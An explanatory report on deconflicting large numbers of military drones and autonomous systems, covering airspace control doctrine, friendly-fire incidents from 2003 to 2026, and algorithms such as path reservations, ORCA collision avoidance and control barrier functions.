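# Deconfliction and Learned Cooperation Among Large Numbers of Autonomous Systems on the Battlefield

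## What is deconfliction, and why do numbers make it harder?

Deconfliction means arranging the actions of separate actors so that they do not interfere with or endanger one another. Armed forces use the word mainly for aircraft, shells and missiles sharing the same airspace, but the need arises throughout the battlespace, which includes the land, sea, air, space, radio spectrum and networks in which a military operation takes place. When deconfliction fails, the result can range from a wasted flight to fratricide, or friendly fire, in which a force harms its own people or equipment.

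Until recently, deconfliction mostly meant staff officers and controllers keeping crewed aircraft and gun batteries apart. Small drones add many more aircraft to manage. In the foreword to the U.S. Army handbook *Small Unmanned Aircraft System Airspace Management and Control* (Braszko and Marvel, 2025), Brigadier General Cain Baker expects every manoeuvre brigade, a formation of a few thousand soldiers, to employ hundreds of drones soon. Most of the handbook concerns drones with a human operator. Machines that choose their own movements add a further difficulty, because a planner does not know in advance where each one will be.

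Coordination and cooperation both require more than deconfliction. Coordination means acting in an agreed order, and cooperation means acting to help one another. Suppose two drones survey a river for crossing points. If one flies at 200 feet and the other at 600, they are deconflicted, and neither needs to know what the other is doing. If the high drone sweeps the valley first and the low one then visits the places the sweep picked out, they are coordinating. If the low drone loses radio contact behind a ridge and the high one breaks off its own survey to relay the signal, they are cooperating. Relaying the signal doesn't help the high drone's own survey, but it lets the pair report on ground that neither could have reported on alone. This is synergy, a joint result greater than the sum of what the parts would achieve separately.

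Military usage is looser than this, though the U.S. Air Force's doctrine advisory *Control Below the Coordinating Altitude* (2025) lists coordination and deconfliction as separate parts of airspace control. The distinction also separates a swarm, whose members coordinate with one another, from a large number of machines merely launched together. As Scharre writes in *Unleash the Swarm* (2015), "a deluge is not a swarm". His model is the ant colony. Each ant lays a scent trail on its way home from food, and ants on the shorter route return sooner, so their trail grows stronger and more ants follow it. The colony settles on the best route although no ant has compared the routes. Engineers call such a pattern emergent behaviour because nobody programmed it into any single member. Scharre adds that a force of many separately moving elements needs far more organisation and communication than one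 made of a few large formations.

### Four kinds of interference

The most familiar kind of interference is over physical space, when two objects need the same place at the same time. For example, a platoon might send up a small drone to look over a ridge while a helicopter comes down the valley. Braszko and Marvel tell drone crews to "go to ground" at once if they see a helicopter. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Airspace Control* (2024) suggests that smaller drones use the low routes set aside for slow aircraft. France entered a formal reservation, objecting that this could endanger every helicopter formation on those routes and that each user of such a route must know that others are using it.

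Interference over tasks is easier to overlook because it leaves no wreckage. For example, two platoons might each send a drone to watch the same crossroads while nobody watches the bridge, even though neither crew has broken a rule.

Drones also have to share the radio spectrum. A drone typically depends on a near-continuous exchange of data with its operator, and NATO asks planners to protect that link from friendly interference as well as enemy attack. Units commonly cut the link to their own drones when they switch on a jammer against enemy ones. A drone that loses its link follows a programmed routine, which may be to circle while it tries to regain contact, divert to another airfield or fly home. Radio interference can therefore cause an airspace conflict within seconds, because the drone may be circling in airspace that a planner has assigned to someone else.

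The last kind is over information. Two observation posts report the same truck from different sides, and the map at headquarters shows two. Or one sensor mistakes a tractor for an armoured vehicle, three machines pass the report on, and a fourth counts it as three confirmations. Kott (2018), in *Challenges and Characteristics of Intelligent Autonomy for Internet of Battle Things*, writes that an intelligent machine on the battlefield will have to cope with other machines' mistaken observations and conclusions, as well as deception by the enemy.

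### Procedural and positive control

Procedural control is one of two methods air forces use to prevent physical interference. It keeps actors apart by rules that everyone receives in advance. A planner reserves a block of airspace and publishes its boundaries, altitude limits and hours in an order. Other users stay out or ask permission before entering. NATO calls such a block a restricted operating zone and lists refuelling orbits, landing zones and artillery fire as typical uses.

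A kill box, by contrast, loosens restrictions. It is one cell of a three-dimensional grid over the map. Once a commander opens it, aircraft may attack surface targets inside it without coordinating each attack with other friendly forces. Friendly ground troops stay outside the box or in a protected area within it, and aircrews must still follow the rules of engagement.

The U.S. Army's procedural method separates small drones mostly by height. In Braszko and Marvel's example, the smallest drones stay at treetop level, short-range reconnaissance drones at or below 300 feet, medium-range ones at or below 1,000 feet, and long-range ones typically between 2,000 and 4,000 feet. They also describe a standing zone for each battalion, open around the clock, with a ceiling of up to 300 feet. It reaches from about 3 kilometres behind the battalion's own front line to 3 kilometres beyond its objective,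 and most short-range flights inside it need no separate request. This is sensible, but it shifts much of the work to platoon and company leaders, who must keep the drones inside the zone apart from one another.

Positive control keeps actors apart by tracking, identifying and directing them as they move, as a civilian air traffic controller does. It requires radar or other surveillance, a reliable way to tell friend from foe, and a working communications link to every user. According to NATO, it reduces risk more than procedural control does but needs more equipment and staff. An enemy can degrade it by jamming or a cyber attack, so commanders must have procedural measures ready as a fallback.

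Heavy traffic makes both methods harder to use. NATO warns that positive control may not be reliable for all users at once when traffic is heavy, and it names drones and artillery fire as examples. Its remedy is more procedural measures, although it describes procedural control as effective for "low-density airspace situations". In an intermediate method, a local headquarters adjusts times and places inside a busy zone as events unfold, but NATO says this may require so many people and radios that a unit can sustain it only for a limited time.

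Both methods also rely on people at nearly every step. Braszko and Marvel describe how a request to fly a medium-range drone goes from the operator to company leaders, then to the battalion's operations officer, and then to an airspace cell at brigade, which fits the flight in among the other users. The theatre-wide orders above this follow a cycle of 72 or 96 hours. For a long-range flight, Braszko and Marvel recommend at least 30 minutes' notice so that the brigade can send a request to the division. NATO's sample risk table also includes human decisions among its conditions. It lists a separation of 2 kilometres horizontally and 1 kilometre vertically between a drone and a crewed aircraft as acceptable only if troops in contact need immediate air support, the pilot takes responsibility for keeping clear, and the ground commander approves.

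This is workable with a handful of drones. But suppose 300 drones are spread evenly over an area 10 kilometres square, and a helicopter flies through the middle. A circle of 2 kilometres' radius around the helicopter covers about 12.6 square kilometres, so it would contain about 38 drones at any moment, and the pilot cannot be responsible for the distance to each.

In *Real-time Airspace Awareness and De-confliction for Future Battles* (2020), DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced a programme to predict airspace conflicts by algorithm. The programme's manager, Paul Zablocky, described existing practice as largely manual, with fairly static corridors and coordination by voice. In an advisory five years later, the U.S. Air Force still maintained that existing doctrine is a sound architecture and that the difficulty is handling large numbers. But the advisory leaves open whether a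 loitering munition, a weapon that circles until it finds a target, counts as an aircraft or as artillery fire. It also leaves open who has the authority to prevent fratricide when crewed aircraft, drones and artillery conflict. The answers determine which rules apply to a machine.

### The arithmetic of pairs

Deconfliction gets harder with numbers because the pairs of agents that can conflict multiply faster than the agents themselves. Each of *n* agents can get in the way of *n* − 1 others, and multiplying the two counts every pair twice, so the number of pairs is *n*(*n* − 1)/2. Ten times as many agents make roughly a hundred times as many pairs. Suppose, for illustration, that each pair has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a conflict in an hour.

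| Agents | Pairs | Expected conflicts per hour | Chance of at least one in an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 0.00045 | 0.045% |
| 100 | 4,950 | about 0.05 | about 5% |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | about 5 | over 99% |

A force of 100 agents would have one conflict about every 20 hours, while a force of 1,000 with equally good machines and equally strict rules would have one every 12 minutes.

The last column assumes that the pairs are independent, meaning that one conflict makes another neither more nor less likely. The expected number does not need that assumption, because averages add up whether or not the events are linked. In practice, conflicts are often linked, because a drone that swerves to avoid a second may cross the path of a third. If each pair's chance of conflict stays the same, these links do not change the hourly average, but the conflicts cluster in short bursts separated by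 long quiet periods. If swerving creates new conflicts, the average rises as well.

The assumption of even density is more important. A constant chance of meeting for every pair implies that all the agents roam over the same area and mix evenly, however many there are. If the 1,000 agents are spread over ten times the area, each pair meets about a tenth as often. The expected number of meetings then falls from 5 an hour to 0.5, only ten times the figure for 100 agents in the original area. Meetings increase with the square of the number of agents because a fixed area becomes more crowded. If the area grows in proportion to the force, meetings increase only in that proportion too.

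Dividing an area into zones does little by itself to reduce the expected number of meetings. If the original area is split into ten boxes with 100 agents in each, only 49,500 pairs can still meet, but each pair shares a tenth of the space and meets about ten times as often, so the expected number stays near 5. A reserved zone helps when it has a single user, leaves empty space between users, or holds traffic that follows a common pattern, as in a one-way corridor. Methods that let vehicles avoid one another as they go, without a planner, reduce each pair's chance of meeting rather than the number of pairs.

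Distance protects less well against the other kinds of interference. A strong transmitter can drown out receivers far outside its own box, and a false report can spread across the whole network.

### Agents, policies and rewards

An agent is a machine or program that senses its surroundings and chooses its own actions. Its policy, π, is the rule that turns an observation, *o*, into an action, *a*, written *a* = π(*o*). An engineer can write the policy by hand, with rules such as "climb if another aircraft comes within 50 metres". Or the engineer can supply only a reward, a number that the agent learns to increase, and let the agent find a policy by trial and error. Training several agents this way while each affects the others' results is called multi-agent reinforcement learning.

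Much then depends on whose results the reward measures. For example, two drones might be searching for lost supply crates, with ten crates in area A and four in area B. If both search the same area, each finds half the crates there. If both receive the group's total as their reward, they are in a shared-interest situation, because neither can gain at the other's expense. Together they find 14 crates if they split up and 10 if they both search A. But one drone has to search B, and if the two cannot communicate, they may choose the same area.

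If each drone receives only the crates it finds itself, the situation is mixed-motive, meaning that the drones' interests partly agree and partly clash. If its partner goes to A, a drone gets five crates by following and four by going to B. If its partner goes to B, it gets ten crates in A and two in B. A is the better choice in either case, so both drones go there, and the group finds 10 crates instead of 14. This loss does not show in the individual scores. The second drone in A receives five crates, but its marginal contribution, which is the group's result with it minus the result without it, is zero.

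Machines on the same side can fall into this without any ill will among their owners, simply because two units or two manufacturers measure success separately.

### The Internet of Battle Things

The idea of a battlefield crowded with machines that must learn one another's behaviour comes largely from a few papers by researchers at and around the U.S. Army Research Laboratory. Kott, Alberts and Wang (2015), in *War of 2050*, report on a March 2015 workshop where over 30 technologists, scientists, soldiers and futurists tried to picture war 35 years ahead. They foresaw intelligent systems everywhere and forces that organise themselves on a large scale. They thought hierarchical command had worked well for complicated operations but would be less suited to a battlefield where many of the actors have some autonomy. These views were informed opinion, and the article cites no study to support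 the claim about hierarchy.

The name and the best-known number came a year later in *The Internet of Battle Things* (Kott, Swami and West, 2016), which summarises a planning meeting that the laboratory held in November 2015. Kott, Swami and West expected networked sensors, vehicles, munitions and wearable devices to become dominant in warfare in 20 to 30 years, and they gave a million things per square kilometre as "not an unreasonable target for exploration". This was a research target for a special case, a brigade in a very large city that makes use of the civilian devices already there. In 2018 Kott called the same number "not an unreasonable expectation", adding no evidence except the remark that one apartment building can contain thousands of devices. Most of the million would therefore be civilian property, and many, such as thermometers with radios, would not be agents because they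 make no choices. The 2016 article carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the views of its authors' employers, so it should not be read as an Army plan.

A million devices make just under 500 billion pairs, too many for planners to write a rule for each, but the difficulty of predicting the devices' behavior matters more than their number. Kott, Swami and West reasoned that a force borrowing a city's devices cannot know beforehand how they behave, so it needs a way to learn this automatically during the operation. Kott later extended the claim to every machine on the battlefield, arguing that designs, makers and training will differ too much for any machine to rely on fixed assumptions about the others it meets. Researchers call the hardest version of this problem zero-shot coordination, in which agents must cooperate without having trained together or met before. The argument is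 strong for foreign and civilian devices but weaker for machines that one army buys for itself, because an army with enough discipline can impose common standards and train its machines together.

Kott, Swami and West also expected machines to compete for radio channels, which automatic systems would continually allocate among them. They thought the most severe limit would be human attention. Participants at the meeting guessed that the flow of data would need to shrink by a factor of 10<sup>15</sup> before people could use it.

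None of the three papers reports an experiment, and in 2018 Kott judged the necessary learning to be far beyond the AI of the day. Machines would have to learn from a few unlabelled examples, with little electrical power and broken communications. Some of the examples would be meant to deceive them. As the 2016 paper points out, an enemy can follow a regular pattern until the machines learn to treat it as normal, and then hide an attack inside it.

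## What happens now when friendly systems interfere with one another?

Friendly systems interfere with one another even when only a few are involved. In the best-documented cases, a few missile batteries or a single warship fired on friendly aircraft that were flying home. The loss of a crewed aircraft usually leads to an inquiry, so more is known about these cases than about lost drones.

Most cases of friendly systems interfering with one another involve identification friend or foe, or IFF. A radar station sends out a coded radio query, and a transponder on a friendly aircraft answers automatically. An answer is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is an enemy, because a friendly aircraft also fails to answer when its transponder has lost power or the station does not have the right codes.

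### The Patriot losses of 2003

A U.S. Patriot air defence battery shot down a British Tornado in the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, killing both crew members. The aircraft was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the battery's computer had classed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions. The Patriot crew therefore saw a symbol for a missile coming straight at them. They queried it by IFF (identification friend or foe) and got no answer. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

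The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry found weaknesses in almost every safeguard that might have caught the mistake. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. Ground crew had tested the transponder before the engines started, and the navigator had checked the switches, but the board found no firm evidence that the transponder answered any query during the flight. There was a procedure for aircraft with failed IFF, but the crew could follow it only if they knew of the failure. The battery also lacked the codes for a simpler, unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used.

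The Patriot battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States. The crew could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, so they lacked the wider picture of the airspace that would have made it easier to recognise a friendly aircraft with a dead transponder. Procedural control failed as well. The Tornado kept to the published speed and height for its return, but the board thought it might have taken a different route if planners had considered the Patriots' positions and range.

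The computer's criteria for classifying a target as an anti-radiation missile covered missiles from all over the world, and were broad enough to include a descending Tornado. The board wanted narrower criteria, based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. It also judged that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But Patriot crews had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

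U.S. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, gave a narrower explanation. Its investigators blamed the transponder for the misidentification and found that the crew had acted within existing procedures, according to the military news story *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The two accounts are compatible, but the British one is more useful. Some transponder failures are inevitable, and the British account explains why one was enough to kill two people. Only one of the eight contributory factors on the board's list was a fault in the Tornado's own equipment.

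On 2 April, Patriots shot down a U.S. Navy F/A-18C (The Register, *Patriot missile*, 2004), killing its pilot. This time the system had classed the aircraft as a ballistic missile. In a third incident, a U.S. aircraft fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy missile site. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed all three. It found that encrypted IFF had performed very poorly, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed the problem after many training exercises had revealed it. It also found that Patriot batteries, radar aircraft and warships could not reliably share what they detected or determine when two of them were tracking the same object.

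According to the panel's figures, Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Patriots also wrongly engaged two friendly aircraft, or about one for every 20,500 sorties. These errors were rare relative to the number of flights, but they accounted for two of the eleven targets engaged, almost one in five.

The public summary gives no failure rate for IFF. But if one friendly flight in 100 had failed to answer and no enemy missile had ever answered, 410 friendly flights and nine missiles would have been silent over the month. A crew that took silence as proof of an enemy would have been wrong about 98% of the time. Crews also have to use speed, height and direction to tell missiles from friendly aircraft, and in the Tornado's case the criteria for these were too loose to separate the two.

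In the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*, Philip Coyle, a former head of testing at the Pentagon, argued that almost any aircraft over Iraq had to be American or British, so he could not see why Patriots were shooting at aircraft at all. But the crew that fired on the Tornado did not think they were shooting at an aircraft, so a stricter rule about aircraft would not have stopped them. This objection does not apply to Coyle's other point, that a system that cannot tell an aircraft from a missile needs stricter rules for firing at either.

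The panel described the operating protocol as "largely automatic", a design suited to heavy missile attacks but not to a sky full of friendly aircraft, and recommended more control by operators. SpaceNews summarised these findings as a case of too much autonomy, which goes a little further than the panel did. The British inquiry lists "autonomous" operation among its contributory factors, but there the word means that the battery was cut off from its headquarters. Human operators launched the missile that hit the Tornado, and they had no reason to doubt their screen and nobody to ask.

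### A cruiser and its own carrier's jets

The United States Navy made a similar mistake 21 years later, despite having newer equipment and a shared data network. In the early hours of 22 December 2024, local time, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired a missile at each of two F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The crew of the first jet saw the missile turn towards them and ejected before it struck. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind its target. The cruiser also targeted a third jet but did not fire on it. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that sailors had mistaken the first jet for an anti-ship missile from the Houthis, the Yemeni movement that had attacked the ships that night.

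The Navy's investigators traced the error to failures that evening and in the weeks before. Link 16, the radio network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been unreliable for weeks. That night it failed for about three hours and came back a little over two hours before the shooting, according to the timeline in Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). The ship's IFF equipment had also broken down repeatedly. Nobody had properly reported the faults up the chain of command, and the sailors on watch did not know that IFF was not working. This was worse than having no IFF, because a crew that knew its equipment was broken would have discounted a missing reply, while this crew had reason to treat one as evidence that an aircraft was not friendly.

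The cruiser's other sources of information were also limited. It had reduced its radar coverage so that its helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before firing. The radar aircraft overhead had trouble with its radar. Commanders had not fully approved that night's air defence plan or sent it to every unit. When the Houthis responded to an American strike sooner than expected, commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the ships, which surprised the cruiser's captain enough to call his superiors. Later, observers on the cruiser believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. When two jets then appeared, the ship's displays showed them as "unknown".

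Somebody called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." The officer supervising the battle gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. The cruiser had launched both missiles within about a minute, so the delay does not explain the loss of the jet, but it left the aircraft still in the air without the protection of such an order.

Here the investigators did blame the captain who decided to fire. They held that his decision was wrong given all the information available to him, although action at several levels could have prevented it. The Navy relieved him of command. The investigators also pointed to a lack of practice. The cruiser had operated with the carrier's group on only seven of the 45 days before the shooting. One official told them that a two-day joint exercise had left no time to find out what did not work and try something else.

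A Navy officer told reporters, including TWZ, that the software problem behind the IFF fault affected ships across the fleet. The Navy said it had spent more than $55 million since the incident on correcting Aegis, which connects a warship's radar, displays and weapons. The public version of the investigation blacks out many of its conclusions, so outsiders cannot judge how much the Navy attributed the incident to the software and how much to the crew.

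### Three F-15s over Kuwait

The largest and least explained recent loss came on 2 March 2026, local time, when Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three U.S. F-15E fighters over Kuwait during the war with Iran. All six crew members ejected and survived. U.S. Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) confirmed the cause the same day and said that Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones had been attacking at the time. Kuwait acknowledged the error. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* lists the three jets among 81 American aircraft lost or damaged in the campaign.

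The "air defences" may have been another fighter rather than a missile battery on the ground. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cites people familiar with the incident who said at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 was believed responsible. The Wall Street Journal's sources attributed all three losses to a single F/A-18, a claim that Janes called uncorroborated. That would mean one pilot made the same mistake three times, which is highly improbable, especially at close range, according to TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18's Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day*. The investigation's findings have not been published, so nobody outside it can say which safeguard failed.

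A day earlier, defenders in Kuwait had suffered the opposite failure when an Iranian drone hit a command post at Port Shuaiba and killed six U.S. soldiers. Radar never detected the drone, according to an Army review described in The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026). About 20 minutes before the strike, a loudspeaker had announced that it was safe to leave the bunkers.

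In general, a defender who demands more proof before firing will kill fewer friends but let more attackers through. Port Shuaiba is a poor example of this trade-off, so the two events should not be treated as opposite ends of one scale. Nobody had seen the drone there, and even a more permissive rule about firing would not have helped.

### Small drones in Ukraine

In Ukraine, friendly systems routinely interfere with one another, occasionally with disastrous results. Ukrainian units jam their own drones along with Russian ones, because both sides use the same radio frequencies and a jammer's noise reaches every receiver tuned to them. An infantry company that switches on a jammer when it hears a drone approaching may prevent an attack, but it may also blind a reconnaissance drone that the next company has sent to find the attackers. Leaving the jammer off would expose the first company to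 attack, so neither choice is safe unless the two companies have talked beforehand.

Units also mistake their own drones for the enemy's. A soldier who sees a small drone overhead has seconds to decide whose it is, and usually has no identification friend or foe (IFF) system to help. Fitting every small drone with a secure transponder would solve only part of the problem at best, because many come down in enemy territory, where the enemy could study the transponder and its codes.

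So before a flight, units message their neighbours to say where and when the drone will pass, and the neighbours agree not to jam or shoot at drones in that corridor. This is improvised procedural control. It depends on the message reaching the soldier with the jammer or the gun before the drone does, and a change of route or a late take-off can make the agreement useless.

Losses from friendly action are hard to measure. When a drone pilot loses the video feed, the cause may be a Russian jammer, a Ukrainian one, another drone on the same channel or a hill blocking the signal, and the wreck often cannot be recovered. To separate these causes, an investigator would have to match the time and place of each loss against records of every jammer nearby. Percentages from drone units and jammer manufacturers are estimates unless they rest on such records, and manufacturers have a commercial interest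 in the figures.

### Would more autonomy have helped?

Leaving the decision to a person has not reliably prevented friendly fire. Bad identification, missing information and haste recur whether a computer, a crew or a lone pilot does most of the identifying. The Patriot's computer misclassified the Tornado, and a crew with a minute to decide accepted the result. On the Gettysburg, the crew put together the false picture themselves, and the captain acted on it. In 1994, American F-15 pilots shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people.

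Advocates of more automation can point to tasks that people handled badly in these cases. Software could have tested the Gettysburg's IFF continuously and put a warning on every screen when it failed. It could have tracked which jets were still in the air. It could have sent a pilot's plea to cease fire to every weapon operator at once. These functions would give people better information or hold back a shot without requiring a machine to choose a target. The drawback is that an enemy who can imitate a friend, or fake a plea, gains some protection.

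Letting the machine fire by itself is much harder to defend on this record. Software that receives no IFF reply, no Link 16 data and a flight path resembling a missile's will reach the same wrong answer as a crew, only faster. The software reached the wrong answer in the Tornado's case, and quick firing removed the few moments in which it might have corrected itself. Every machine running the same flawed program can also make the same mistake on the same night, as the fleet-wide IFF problem suggests.

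Slower control with more human involvement may not always be safer. The Defense Science Board recommended more oversight by operators, but it also predicted wars in which Patriots would face missiles and aircraft at the same time. Operators would then have more to check and less time to check it, and how much people can supervise in those conditions is a separate question.

The claim that autonomy would have multiplied these losses is plausible but unproven, because people decided to fire in both of the cases with detailed public findings, the Tornado and the Gettysburg. But an increase in flights could multiply the losses by itself. If a defence kept the Patriots' rate of one wrongful engagement in about 20,500 friendly flights, and friendly drones made 10,000 flights a day within its range, it would fire on a friendly drone about once every two days. Autonomy makes that many flights easier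 to reach because each drone no longer needs its own pilot.

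## How can many vehicles keep apart without a central controller?

Many vehicles can keep apart without a person directing each one if they settle their paths before they set off, or if each avoids the others on the way. Settling paths in advance automates the reserved zones of procedural control. Avoidance on the way is closer to how pedestrians move on a busy pavement, where few people collide even though they haven't agreed on routes. Most proposed drone systems use both methods.

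### Reserving a path

A path reservation sets aside a series of boxes of airspace for a flight, each for a stated period. Engineers call each box a four-dimensional volume because it has a length, width, height and time. Before take-off, a program compares the new flight's boxes with those already reserved for other flights. Two flights conflict only if their boxes overlap in both space and time, so two drones may pass over the same crossroads ten minutes apart, or at the same time at different heights. If the program finds a conflict, the new flight needs another route, height or departure time.

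ASTARTE (Air Space Total Awareness for Rapid Tactical Execution), a conflict-prediction programme that DARPA announced in 2020, applies this idea to the airspace above an army division. DARPA divided the work into algorithms, sensors and a virtual test laboratory. The algorithms were to predict conflicts, propose solutions with a level of risk attached to each, and direct the sensors to keep the picture of the airspace current. The sensors were to be low-cost and to track munitions and stray balloons as well as aircraft. ASTARTE sends its results to the command systems that units already use, so that the services and allies do not all have to buy a new one.

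In late 2022, at Fort Leavenworth in Kansas, ASTARTE software planned routes through a simulated battle. An Army planning program sent it requests with start and end points, times and a range of altitudes. The software returned complete routes that avoided friendly aircraft, missiles and artillery fire as well as enemy fire. It produced complex alternative routes in seconds, according to DARPA (2023). Army guidance recommends at least 30 minutes' notice for a long-range drone flight, so the software could save a lot of time, although people would still need to approve the flight.

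Later tests included real traffic. The 505th Command and Control Wing's *Air Force, Army Battle Labs work with DARPA on ASTARTE* describes one at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, where soldiers and airmen ran a mock airspace centre using both simulated data and live data from Red Flag, a large flying exercise. The programme's manager reported that they relied much less on older systems than in previous tests and better understood how the software worked. The Army and Air Force also tried ASTARTE at Fort Irwin in California, in an exercise that combined artillery, aeroplanes and attack helicopters, according to Shephard's *US services test Raytheon ASTARTE AI-enabled software system*, which reports an announcement by the manufacturer. The accounts of the Leavenworth and Nellis tests give no rate of collisions or near misses, so they are evidence that the software is quick and usable, but not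 that it is safe.

The international standards body ASTM has published a standard for reserving airspace for civil drones, *Standard Specification for UAS Traffic Management (UTM) UAS Service Supplier (USS) Interoperability* (2021). Each drone operator files plans with a service supplier, usually a company, and the suppliers check one another's reservations through a shared directory, so no single computer plans all the flights. ASTM estimates that reservations make a mid-air collision roughly 100 to 1,000 times less likely, depending mainly on how many operators take part and how often flights deviate from their plans.

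A drone may sometimes leave its reserved box. The standard requires it to stay inside for at least 95% of its flight time, so it may spend up to a minute of a 20-minute flight outside. Two drones with adjoining boxes could therefore both stray across the shared boundary without breaking the rule. In *A Method of Compliance for Achieving Target Collision Risk in UTM Operations*, Xue, Kuo and colleagues (2024) calculated the risk of collision between pairs of such boxes and concluded that services should leave a buffer between them. They had to assume how a drone's position varies around its planned path, because the 95% rule alone does not limit how far it may stray.

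### Why reservations fail

A reservation depends on a forecast of where a vehicle will be, and wind or a late take-off can invalidate it. One event can also invalidate many reservations at once. *UTM Performance Under Stressing Scenarios* (Jessen, 2025) simulates a city where a new airspace restriction forces the operators of 40 planned flights to file new plans. At the same moment, a drone already in the air drifts off its plan. It has 60 seconds to get a new plan before it must declare a contingency, and it may have to end its flight early.

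Each supplier in the simulation checked a proposed flight against the current list of reservations. If the list changed before the check finished, the supplier had to start again, up to five times. When the 40 new plans arrived within 30 seconds, restarts were so frequent that the slowest checks took nearly 30 seconds. Checking for conflicts could therefore take nearly half of the airborne drone's minute, before anyone had worked out a route or sent it to the drone. Jessen tested a single scenario with a simple check that did not negotiate or reroute, so 40 is not a general limit. But any service that worked this way would have the same problem, because more requests cause more restarts, and a longer check is more likely to need another restart.

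Slow connections also affect who gets the airspace. The simulated service accepted flights in the order their checks finished, and it always rejected one flight when both suppliers had equally good connections. As Jessen slowed the other supplier's connection, the service became more likely to accept that flight. On a battlefield, an enemy could slow one unit's network so that other units' flights were accepted first, without jamming any drones. ASTM's *Revision of F3548-21 Standard Specification for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* lists priority, pre-emption, negotiation and fairness among the topics for the standard's next version.

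A broken link is worse than a slow one because a drone that cannot receive a new plan may either follow its old one or begin its lost-link routine, and the service cannot tell which. To be certain of avoiding the drone, other vehicles would have to stay out of the whole area it could have reached. At 10 m/s, that area is a circle with a radius of 600 metres after one minute and 3 kilometres after five. The civil standard covers brief gaps in connection but not places without a lasting connection, so it excludes much of a battlefield under jamming.

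Plans for civil drone traffic therefore add two more layers of protection. Drones are supposed to resolve short-term conflicts with one another in flight, and if that fails, onboard equipment makes the drone swerve at the last moment. *Intent-First Aerial V2V for Tactical Coordination and Separation* (2026) reports that current concepts for resolving conflicts in flight do not define the radio channel between drones, the message format, how recent a message must be, or how a drone can tell that a message is genuine.

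### Velocity obstacles and shared avoidance

In an article published by NASA, Mehrnaz Sabet, who leads a drone-traffic project at Cornell University, compares avoiding collisions in flight to driving. Drivers know their own routes but don't coordinate them with every other driver before leaving, and instead rely on traffic rules along the way. Such rules for drones in open air are often based on the velocity obstacle.

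The centres of two vehicles, A and B, are a distance *d* apart and must stay at least *R* apart. The relative velocity is A's velocity minus B's, which is how A would appear to move to someone riding on B. If it points from A into a circle of radius *R* around B, the vehicles will come too close unless one of them changes course or speed. The relative velocities that point into the circle form a wedge called the velocity obstacle, whose edges each make an angle of arcsin(*R*/*d*) with the line from A to B. Programs usually count only collisions that would happen within a set time, so that distant vehicles do not force needless turns.

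If two vehicles on a collision course each make the whole velocity change needed to avoid the other, they can swing back and forth. Once both have turned away, each vehicle's original course appears clear, so both return to it and the conflict recurs. In 2011 Jur van den Berg and colleagues published optimal reciprocal collision avoidance (ORCA), which prevents this by splitting the change between the vehicles. Each calculates the smallest change in relative velocity that would avoid the collision and makes half of it.

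Suppose two drones are 100 metres apart and fly straight at each other at 10 m/s each, with a combined safety radius of 10 metres. Their relative velocity is 20 m/s, along the middle of the wedge of relative velocities that lead to a collision. The nearest edge of the wedge is 20 × 10/100 = 2 m/s away, so each drone makes half the change, 1 m/s, almost entirely sideways and in opposite directions. They pass 10 metres apart about five seconds later.

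When two drones meet exactly head-on, swerving left or right works equally well, so they need a convention, such as each swerving to its own right. If one swerves right and the other left, they both move to the same side and remain on a collision course.

If the drones react half a second late, the gap between them shrinks by 10 metres. When that leaves 90 metres, the required change in relative velocity rises only slightly, from 2 to 2.2 m/s. The delay matters far more at close range. If the gap is 30 metres when the delay begins, the required change rises from 6.7 to 10 m/s. A drone that detects others from far away can therefore tolerate a slow radio link better than one that detects them late.

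ORCA draws one straight boundary for each neighbour through the set of velocities the vehicle could choose. It then considers only the velocities on the permitted side of every boundary and selects the one closest to the vehicle's preferred velocity. In a dense crowd, the boundaries may leave no permitted velocity, in which case ORCA selects the velocity that violates them least.

### Control barrier functions

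A control barrier function can check an action that any other program has chosen, so engineers also use them in safety filters around learned policies. The designer first defines a safety margin, *h*(*x*), where *x* is the current state of the vehicles, including their positions. The state is safe when *h*(*x*) ≥ 0. For the two drones, *h* can be the distance between them minus 10 metres.

It would be too late to act when *h* reached zero. The method therefore limits how fast the margin may shrink:

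d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*αh*

The designer chooses *α*, a positive number. The condition lets the vehicles approach each other quickly when the margin is large, more slowly as it shrinks, and not at all when it reaches zero. If the condition always holds, *h* never falls below its starting value multiplied by e<sup>−*αt*</sup>, which remains positive.

At each moment, a small optimisation program searches the actions that satisfy the condition for the one closest to the planned action, measured by squared difference. If the planned action already satisfies the condition, the vehicle keeps to it.

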